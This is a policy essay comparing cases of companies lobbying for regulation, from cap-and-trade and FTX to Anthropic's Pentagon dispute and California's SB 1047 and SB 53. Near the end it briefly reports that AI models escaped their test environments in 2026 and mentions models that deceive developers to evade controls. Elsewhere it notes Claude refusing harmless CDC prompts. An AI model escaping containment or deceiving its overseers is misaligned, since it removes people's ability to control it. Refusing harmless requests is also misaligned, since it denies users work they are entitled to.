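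*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) explains large polluters' support for carbon pricing as a way to raise their rivals' costs. For example, Alcoa had long-term contracts for clean hydroelectric power that supplied nearly 70% of its smelting, while its competitor Noranda bought power from a utility that burned mostly coal. Alcoa supported cap and trade. Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

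Kennard's basic model has two companies that sell the same product. A rule raises what each pays to make one unit, and they then compete by choosing how much to produce. In a hypothetical version, production costs nothing before the rule, and the price is 100 minus the total amount that the two companies sell. Each company's profit is then:

Profit = (100 − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² / 9

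| Added cost for the company | Added cost for its rival | Company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,225 | 625 |
| 10 | 15 | 1,003 | 711 |

The company gains only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's costs as to its own. If the rule costs it 5 and its rival 15, it wins enough of the rival's customers to cover its own costs. If the rule costs it 10 instead, it loses. A modest advantage therefore isn't enough to make a company want regulation, and at most one of the two can profit from it.

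Helping the rival can also remove the company's reason to support the rule. If a subsidy cut the rival's added cost from 15 to 9, a company with an added cost of 5 would lose money. Similarly, an AI developer that shares its safety methods with rivals lowers their cost of complying with a safety law and gives up some of the advantage the law would bring it. Sharing those methods would be modest evidence that the developer isn't supporting the law only to burden its rivals.

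Kennard tested her theory on more than 8,000 publicly traded companies. Those whose competitors were in areas that relied more on coal were significantly more likely to lobby for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. This is only a correlation. She counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it, so her count would include any company that endorsed the bill in public while working to weaken it in private.

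Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, objects that scholars have assumed companies prefer market-based regulation to the status quo. He suggests that a company might prefer no climate law but join the negotiations because it expects one to pass and wants it to be mild. Such a company would withdraw its support once a law no longer seemed likely. Kennard's explanation fits Alcoa well, and Grumbach's may fit members with less to gain from a carbon price, though their public endorsements would have looked the same.

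USCAP published a detailed plan in January 2009, and the House based the Waxman-Markey bill on it. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, describes unequal negotiations. A company could bargain inside USCAP for a bill that suited it while also belonging to a trade association that opposed the bill. The environmental groups needed an agreement, so they kept making concessions on free permits for polluters and on offsets, which let companies pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making their own.

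The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing it. Lobbying seems to have hurt the bill overall, as Meng and Rode estimated, but Skocpol blames the coalition's strategy more. USCAP's members assumed that business support would bring Republican votes, but it brought none in the Senate. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they knew what "cap and trade" meant, so opponents could define it for everyone else as "cap and tax".

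Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with the one for health reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. A coalition of unions and community groups spent $47 million organising in dozens of states and pressed legislators to pass the health bill when it was in trouble. Climate campaigners spent far more, but mostly on insider bargaining and advertising. Her comparison is suggestive, although health reform was also a longstanding Democratic priority, and coal and oil divided the party on climate. Insider bargaining had also worked before. In 1990 an environmental group and an electric utility executive helped President George H. W. Bush pass a similar trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain, and it cut emissions at a lower cost than expected.

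The coalition may also have been too narrow. According to *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition*, most corporate opposition to climate action came from outside the highest-emitting industries, often from companies that bought from or sold to heavy emitters. Recruiting some polluters did nothing to win over these other companies.

The attempt to pass a national cap on carbon emissions failed. Skocpol thinks it also made later action harder by provoking opponents who then gained influence in the Republican Party. The bill's sponsors disagree, saying in E&E News' *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* that it laid the groundwork for later climate efforts. Both could be true, but the environmental groups had made their concessions in return for a law they never got. An AI safety group that softens its demands to win a company's support runs the same risk.

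### FTX and the crypto bill

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX in 2019, presented himself as a responsible leader in a reckless industry. He testified before Congress several times and said that crypto trading needed federal oversight. He was also one of the largest political donors in the 2022 elections and had promised to give most of his fortune to charity.

FTX had a lot to gain from oversight by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Most of its business was offshore, and it wanted to offer more products to Americans. It already owned a small American exchange, LedgerX, which the CFTC supervised. Many people in the industry expected the CFTC to be an easier regulator than the Securities and Exchange Commission, which claimed authority over much of the same market.

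Bankman-Fried backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced in August 2022. It would have given the CFTC authority to regulate trading in digital commodities such as bitcoin. Some crypto developers complained that the bill would suit large exchanges like FTX and threaten decentralised ones, which use software instead of a company to handle trades. The criticism grew in October, when Bankman-Fried published his own proposed standards for the industry.

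Congress never voted on the bill. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX went bankrupt because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of their deposits. Days later he told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in messages Vox published, that his talk of supporting regulation had been mostly public relations. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said some of the stolen money had paid for political donations. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, but they missed the rise in crypto prices that followed.

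Bankman-Fried was dishonest, but the bill he promoted might have stopped him if the CFTC had been able to enforce it against FTX's main exchange. It would have required exchanges to protect customers' assets and keep them separate from their own money, which he failed to do. LedgerX, the part of FTX already under CFTC supervision, still had its customers' money when the rest of the company collapsed. The case therefore doesn't necessarily show that nobody should trust a company that asks for regulation.

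Officials could have learned more from FTX's accounts than from the policy views of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The head of the CFTC told senators that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months about an application from LedgerX. They did not learn of the missing deposits in those meetings, because the CFTC had no authority to inspect FTX's offshore exchange. Officials likewise learn little from an AI company's support for a law about how safely it trains and tests its models, and would have to inspect the company to find out.

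### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

The Montreal Protocol set limits that governments could check on how much of a few chemicals each country could produce, and fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated the business. Tobacco companies could argue for years about whether a new cigarette was less harmful, because little research linked particular ingredients to particular diseases. Regulating AI is closer to regulating tobacco. Regulators can check whether a company published a safety report or ran a test, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

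Independent science mattered for a similar reason. DuPont employed good atmospheric scientists, but the panel whose findings led the company to abandon CFCs had only one industry member, a DuPont scientist, who couldn't control what the panel concluded. Tobacco companies had far more influence over research on their products. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up a working group on smoking that included industry representatives, and a federal judge later found that the industry had used it to neutralise research on the health effects of cigarettes. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how Philip Morris planned in 1999 to get involved in another scientific review, on less harmful products. If AI companies fund or supply most of the research on AI risk, officials will find it harder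 to tell when a company's proposal is too weak.

Regulators will also find it harder to challenge companies without experts of their own. EPA staff had worked on CFCs since the 1970s and could argue for a ten-year phase-out when DuPont wanted up to 30 years. An agency also needs the authority to act on its expertise. The FDA had scientists too, but the 2009 law required it to consider whether each new standard was technically achievable and whether it might create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected these requirements to lead to years of lawsuits.

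DuPont also happened to share the public's interest in making CFC restrictions work, because it could sell its expensive substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Philip Morris made its money from cigarettes and had no commercial reason to want people to quit. AI companies are in between. A serious accident could ruin a developer, and customers pay for reliable models, but a frontier developer also earns more by releasing stronger models sooner. Its interests match the public's most closely on rules that make every developer's models more reliable, and least on rules that would delay its own best model.

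Interests can also diverge after a law passes. DuPont supported ending CFCs and then fought limits on their replacements. Its opposition did limited damage, because governments could tighten the rules as the evidence improved. By contrast, the first federal law on cigarette warnings, in 1965, barred states from regulating cigarette advertising, and Congress didn't lift that ban until 2009. If a careful AI company helps write a federal law that preempts state laws, the country could be stuck with the company's view of the risks long after the evidence has changed.

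The climate bill failed even though it had a measurable target, strong independent science behind it and an experienced agency to enforce much of it. Those features can make a law more useful to the public, but they didn't get the bill the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

### How much four cases can show

These cases are famous, which makes them unusual. Companies have probably asked for and got many dull rules that attracted little attention. With only four cases, several explanations fit equally well. DuPont might have produced the best result because its target was easy to check, because the science was strong or because substitutes were nearly ready. All three were true at once, so the case can't show which mattered most.

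It's also unclear what would have happened if the companies had stayed out. Governments might have restricted CFCs without DuPont, perhaps later or more strictly. Without Philip Morris, Democrats might have written a tougher tobacco law in 2009 or failed to pass any.

The evidence on the two companies is also uneven. Courts exposed Philip Morris's private memos, while Maxwell and Briscoe thank DuPont officials for volunteering their time and knowledge. The companies' reputations may differ partly because outsiders could read more of Philip Morris's internal records. Anthropic is closer to DuPont, since almost everything the public knows about its reasons for lobbying comes from Anthropic itself.

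DuPont and Philip Morris spent years disputing the evidence against their products before they asked for rules. Anthropic, by contrast, has warned about the dangers of AI since it was founded, when it had no product to protect. This makes its concern more credible than theirs was, but it now has far more revenue at stake than it did then.

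## What happens when careful parties refuse or walk out?

According to the vacuum argument, when a careful party stays out of policymaking, everyone else carries on and produces something worse. DuPont, Philip Morris, FTX and the members of USCAP all took part, so their cases can't test this. Companies almost never leave politics altogether, so the available tests are partial. Some companies have quit a trade association, some privacy and health groups have refused to keep negotiating with industry, and in 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for using Claude.

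### The companies that quit the Chamber of Commerce

In September 2009 the US Chamber of Commerce was leading the business campaign against a climate bill that had passed the House and was waiting for the Senate. One Chamber official had called for a public hearing to put climate science on trial. Three electric utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), PNM Resources and Exelon, resigned from the Chamber within three weeks, and Roll Call's *Apple Leaves U.S. Chamber Over Climate Change Spat* (2009) reports that Apple followed on 5 October. Apple wrote that it supported limits on greenhouse gases. It also wrote that it wanted the Chamber to "play a constructive role", according to AFP's *Apple leaves US Chamber of Commerce over climate clash* (2009). Nike gave up its board seat but stayed a member. The Washington Times (2009) counts Nike among five defections.

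The Chamber didn't change its position. It told Apple it was "a shame" that the company would not be part of its efforts, according to *Chamber to Apple*, a post by the environmental group NRDC. In 2010 it challenged in court the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it later fought President Obama's limits on power plant emissions. It endorsed US membership in the Paris climate agreement in 2019 and a market-based climate policy in January 2021, as Democrats were taking control of the White House and the Senate. The 2009 resignations probably had little to do with a change that came ten years later.

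NRDC lists General Electric and Johnson & Johnson as members that said the Chamber did not represent their views on climate. Both kept their membership, and the Chamber didn't change its position for them either.

The companies that left also kept lobbying. PG&E and PNM were founding members of USCAP, and Exelon, which owned more nuclear plants than any other American company, stood to gain from a price on carbon. By leaving, they stopped funding a campaign against a bill they supported, and they lost little because they had another way to reach Congress. An AI company whose trade association opposes a safety bill could do the same. Leaving probably wouldn't change the association's policy, but it would make the company's endorsement of the bill more believable.

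### The facial recognition talks

The privacy groups that left the Commerce Department's talks on facial recognition had no such coalition of companies behind them. In February 2014 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) began convening companies and privacy advocates to write a voluntary code for businesses that use the technology. After 16 months, nine groups left together, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America (Hunton, *Consumer Groups Drop NTIA Multistakeholder Process*). According to the joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), these were the only privacy advocates who had taken part in the full process.

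The privacy groups left the facial recognition talks over consent. They wanted companies to accept, at a minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. According to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates pull out of U.S. facial recognition discussions*, the groups couldn't get agreement even on that. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the design of the talks, in which companies had "no incentive" to accept limits on their business.

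The NTIA said it was disappointed and carried on. In June 2016 the remaining participants, mostly companies and trade associations, agreed on recommended practices. These encouraged companies to tell people about their use of facial recognition, but didn't include getting consent before identifying someone.

The groups had spent 16 months in the talks without winning the point they cared about most, and their departure left industry to write the code. If they had stayed, the code would probably have been a little better, but it would also have carried their names, and companies could have shown it to state legislators as proof that no law was needed.

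The groups also lost little by leaving because the code was voluntary and stronger rules existed elsewhere. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get consent before collecting face scans, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. State law and the courts gave companies the incentive that Grant found missing from the talks. A safety-minded AI company that refused to help write a voluntary federal standard would be in a similar position as long as state AI laws survived. If Congress preempted those laws, the federal talks might be the only ones with any effect.

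### Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Responsibility Deal, in which companies made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. More than 170 companies signed, including the seven largest supermarket chains, according to the BBC's *More groups reject health deal as pledges are unveiled*.

The BBC's *Health groups reject 'responsibility deal' on alcohol* reports that the government also asked health organisations to sign, to show a united front with industry. Six refused because they had serious reservations about the alcohol pledges. They included the British Medical Association and Alcohol Concern, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal* lists all six. Diabetes UK and the British Heart Foundation then also refused, and only three health groups signed at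 the launch. The trade publication Just Food judged that the refusals had "severely undermined" the alcohol part of the deal.

The government went ahead anyway. In 2012, 33 drinks producers and retailers promised to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market by the end of 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. Gornall (2014) investigated the pledge for a medical journal in *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?* In late 2014, the government announced that the companies had already beaten the target. Alcohol researchers at the University of Sheffield objected that the government's method couldn't separate the effect of the pledge from other changes in what people drank.

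Later evaluations mostly supported the groups that had refused. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, funded by the Department of Health, found that companies had begun much of what they promised on food and alcohol before they signed. In 2019, Anthony Laverty of Imperial College London and colleagues found that average salt intake had been falling steadily under an earlier Food Standards Agency programme, and that it fell more slowly after the deal replaced it. They estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke in England by 2017. Other causes may have contributed to the slowdown, since cutting salt gets harder once companies have made the easiest changes.

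The Faculty of Public Health, which represents specialists in the field, joined the deal when other health groups stayed out. It withdrew in 2013, after the government dropped plans for a minimum price for alcohol and plain packs for cigarettes, and said that legislation would have been faster than a "softly softly" approach. One organisation's experience can't settle whether the deal would have been stronger if the other groups had joined, but the Faculty had two years to get more from the inside and concluded that it had failed.

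The refusals didn't bring in a law quickly either. Ministers could still point to the voluntary pledges, although the government's description, *Public health responsibility deal*, stated that these were "not intended to replace Government action". Parliament approved plain cigarette packs in 2015, and a tax on sugary drinks took effect in 2018, but both had many causes. The health groups had at least kept their names off a policy that did little, so they were free to criticise it and ask for something better.

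### A rule that applies to the whole industry

When one participant walks out, the others stay. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, instead aims to limit the whole industry's influence. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the member countries adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and industry-drafted laws. More than 180 parties have joined the treaty. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it.

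If governments followed the guidelines, the vacuum argument would be much weaker for tobacco. No company would have to worry that staying away gave a rival more influence, because officials would limit contact with every company equally. Philip Morris would have gained no special access by supporting regulation.

Governments have followed the guidelines unevenly. The European Union is a party to the treaty, yet leaked documents showed that Philip Morris had more than 160 people lobbying on the tobacco rules that the EU adopted in 2014. Tobacco control groups that publish an index of industry interference still report some in every country they assess. Their reports show that contact persists, but not how much worse it would be without Article 5.3.

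It's also hard to tell whether the article has reduced smoking. Steven Hoffman of York University and colleagues found in 2019 that global cigarette consumption did not fall faster after countries adopted the treaty. But they tested the whole treaty, and most countries have carried out only parts of it. Countries that keep officials and tobacco companies apart also tend to tax cigarettes and restrict advertising, so researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the separation.

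Regulators would lose more expertise if they applied the tobacco guidelines to AI companies. Health officials don't need tobacco companies to tell them how to reduce smoking, but an agency that writes tests for frontier models needs to know how developers build them. AI regulators could still adopt some of the guidelines with very little loss. Congress could require officials to publish their meetings with AI companies, and agencies could take technical evidence from developers without letting them draft the rule.

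### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon awards, and that Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited only a few uses, including "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

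In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all of its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on the use of lethal force by Claude on its own. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force on its own. The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

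Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the law to set the limits and told Anthropic that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed in a December meeting that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. A commander could reasonably object to that, even if he had no plan to spy on Americans.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

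Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never signed a deal.

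### Who took the work

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". A few days later, after heavy public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. But if Hegseth's January order applied to this contract too, OpenAI's limits would add little to what the law already forbids.

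Some details came out only because The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the records. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military requested a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This was a request, and a low refusal rate can also mean that a model no longer refuses harmless questions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a problem with such refusals in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts.

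In March the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, when Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. Rivals could therefore replace a leading AI developer in about seven months, even on classified systems.

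Other companies took Anthropic's place after it left, which seems to support the vacuum argument. But Anthropic could have stayed only by giving up its two restrictions, so the Pentagon would have ended up with a capable model without them either way. By refusing, Anthropic lost revenue and whatever informal influence its staff had on how the military used Claude. It could have kept the restrictions only if the Pentagon had needed Claude badly enough to accept them, and Michael's email suggests that the Pentagon was closer to accepting them than Hegseth's public statements implied.

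### The conflicting rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. The law firm Jones Walker describes the cases as separate tracks within the same dispute.

| Court | What Anthropic challenged | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, Northern California | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a designation under a defence procurement law | Blocked in March, ruled illegal on 27 August |
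| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security | Left in force in April, upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

In the California case, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government relied solely on a four-page memo for its justification. It had since retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's statements to the press.

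The appeals court in Washington was far more willing to defer to Hegseth. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the government didn't trust might be risky enough to justify the designation. In September the same two judges held, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

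Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early December the September ruling still stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. The government has said it will appeal against Lin's decision, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon won't have to buy from it. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its suppliers.

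### Refusing a contract while staying in the debate

Anthropic refused a sale but kept taking part in policymaking. While the company negotiated, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times. Anthropic continued to lobby, and it signed the September accord at the White House four days after losing in the appeals court. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic. In April they were discussing how agencies could use its new Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

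The courts disagreed about why Anthropic was punished. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order, in which the appeals judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal. Lin attributed it to the company's public statements. She noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and that nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly. If Lin is right, the company was punished for trying to influence the debate, and it could probably have declined the contract quietly without losing anything else.

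The dispute also divides people who worry about corporate power. They might agree with Hegseth that elected officials, not a supplier's contract, should decide how the military fights, but still object to the punishment. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching companies.

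### When an absence matters

A party's absence does harm when it was winning concessions that nobody else can win. The privacy groups gave up little by leaving the facial recognition talks, because they had won little there and Illinois already had a stronger law. Leaving is riskier when officials are drafting a binding federal law that will preempt state laws. If a careful company leaves at that point, the companies that stay will know that it can't count on a state legislature to correct the result.

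Refusing takes away legitimacy only if the people in charge need the refuser's name. British ministers had asked for the health groups' signatures, so they lost something when the groups said no. The NTIA had a similar problem when consumer groups left its facial recognition talks. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, whose centre was one of those that left, argued in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* that a process could hardly be called multistakeholder without consumer groups. But the Chamber of Commerce had plenty of other members to speak for, and the Pentagon wanted a capable model, which it could buy elsewhere.

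Members of Congress can use Anthropic's endorsement to present a bill as responsible, so the company has some leverage in withholding it. It can refuse to support a weak bill and still answer technical questions about it. But a company's motives for refusing are harder to judge than a charity's. The British Heart Foundation had no commercial interest in salt, whereas an AI company that rejects a safety bill as too weak may prefer to have no law. Its refusal would be more convincing if it published the changes that would win its support.

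A refusal can also set an example, if it is public and the company loses something by it. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In April, 15 groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the appeals court, and only one brief supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, the trade association TechNet, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The attention probably also helped push OpenAI to tighten its wording on surveillance.

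After watching the past year, other suppliers may instead decide to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic makes the same point in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Staying out of lobbying rarely sets an example, because hardly anyone notices it. If Anthropic closed its Washington office without explanation, the public would not learn what the company had objected to.

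## What has taking part in AI lawmaking achieved?

Anthropic usually puts its objections in writing. Its letters on California's SB 1047 set out its requests in unusual detail, so we can compare those requests with what legislators did.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued for large penalties before anyone was hurt.

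On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of its proposed changes. It agreed that developers should publish safety plans and tell the truth about them, but it wanted each company to decide what to put in its plan. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state office that had never built a frontier model might require the wrong things.

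Anthropic proposed relying on liability instead of state standards. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor safety plan had contributed to it, the developer would be partly liable, even if a terrorist had misused the model. This would give companies a reason to write good plans. But liability is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

The legislature amended the bill in August. The table draws on Anthropic's letters and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

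| What Anthropic asked for | What the legislature did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its functions to another agency |
| Before any harm, penalise only companies that lack a plan, don't follow it, lie about it or pose an imminent danger | Limited civil penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
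| Count the quality of a company's plan in deciding its liability | Agreed |
| Remove criminal penalties | Agreed |
| Exempt cheap modifications of existing models | Exempted those costing under $10 million |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No change |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | No change |
| Drop identity checks on customers of large cloud services | No change |

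Anthropic influenced the bill. Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). A political scientist told the newspaper some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute called the amendments "more about optics than substance", saying they appeased a few leading companies but did little for academics and open-source developers.

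Amodei then wrote a second letter, to Governor Newsom, that placed the new text "halfway" between the original bill and Anthropic's own version (Anthropic, 2024). He thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but added that "we are not certain of this". He still worried that the attorney general could act before any harm had occurred, and that the state could set binding requirements for the companies' auditors.

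Other developers were less supportive, except for Elon Musk of xAI, who endorsed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. Meta was especially concerned about open models. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but wrote that there were "still substantial problems".

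The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate followed 29 to 9. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

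Newsom's objections had little to do with Anthropic's. Amodei had presented the thresholds Newsom objected to as a good way to spare smaller companies. So the amendments didn't save the bill, and it would probably have failed without Anthropic's involvement too, since Newsom would have received a stricter version. An enthusiastic endorsement from Anthropic might have made signing easier for him, but he would still have faced opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI and eight of California's House Democrats.

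### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. In June 2025 they proposed more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener turned some of these recommendations into SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report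 a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own plan.

The law sets no standard for how good a plan has to be, so a company could promise very little and comply by doing very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had supported SB 1047, called it the "weaker sequel" in the AI Safety Newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

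SB 53 is very close to what Anthropic proposed in a July 2024 letter. Companies write their own plans, and the state mostly enforces honesty about them. Anthropic also got several details that the legislature had refused the year before, such as the 15-day deadline and the exclusion of contractors from the whistleblower protections. As the letter requested, the law lets companies redact their published plans while keeping the full versions for five years. But SB 53 leaves out the liability clause, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. Without it, companies have less reason to write a demanding plan.

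The legislature weakened SB 53 shortly before passing it. By the committee's account, these changes were among those meant to address opponents' concerns:

| Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| Main duties for developers with over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| The attorney general could adjust which developers the law covered | A state department can only recommend changes |
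| Companies publish their assessments of models used internally | Companies send the state confidential summaries |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large, and 0.01% for one that takes in $10 billion. A company is more likely to follow its plan for fear of bad publicity than for fear of the fine.

The legislature also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to cases in which someone is harmed. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if the model kills or injures someone. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nobody was physically hurt, so SB 53 probably didn't require the companies to report most of these cases, although a separate clause covers models that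 deceive their developers to get around controls. The public learned about the escapes largely because the companies chose to disclose them.

It's hard to say how responsible Anthropic was for the cuts. The committee listed the company among the bill's supporters, while the opponents were mainly trade groups. But Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the legislature published the narrower text. It may have been waiting for the cuts, or only for a final version to read. In its endorsement, it asked that regulators be able to update the rules, although the legislature had just removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

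In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. The final law lets California accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict. After the bill passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law.

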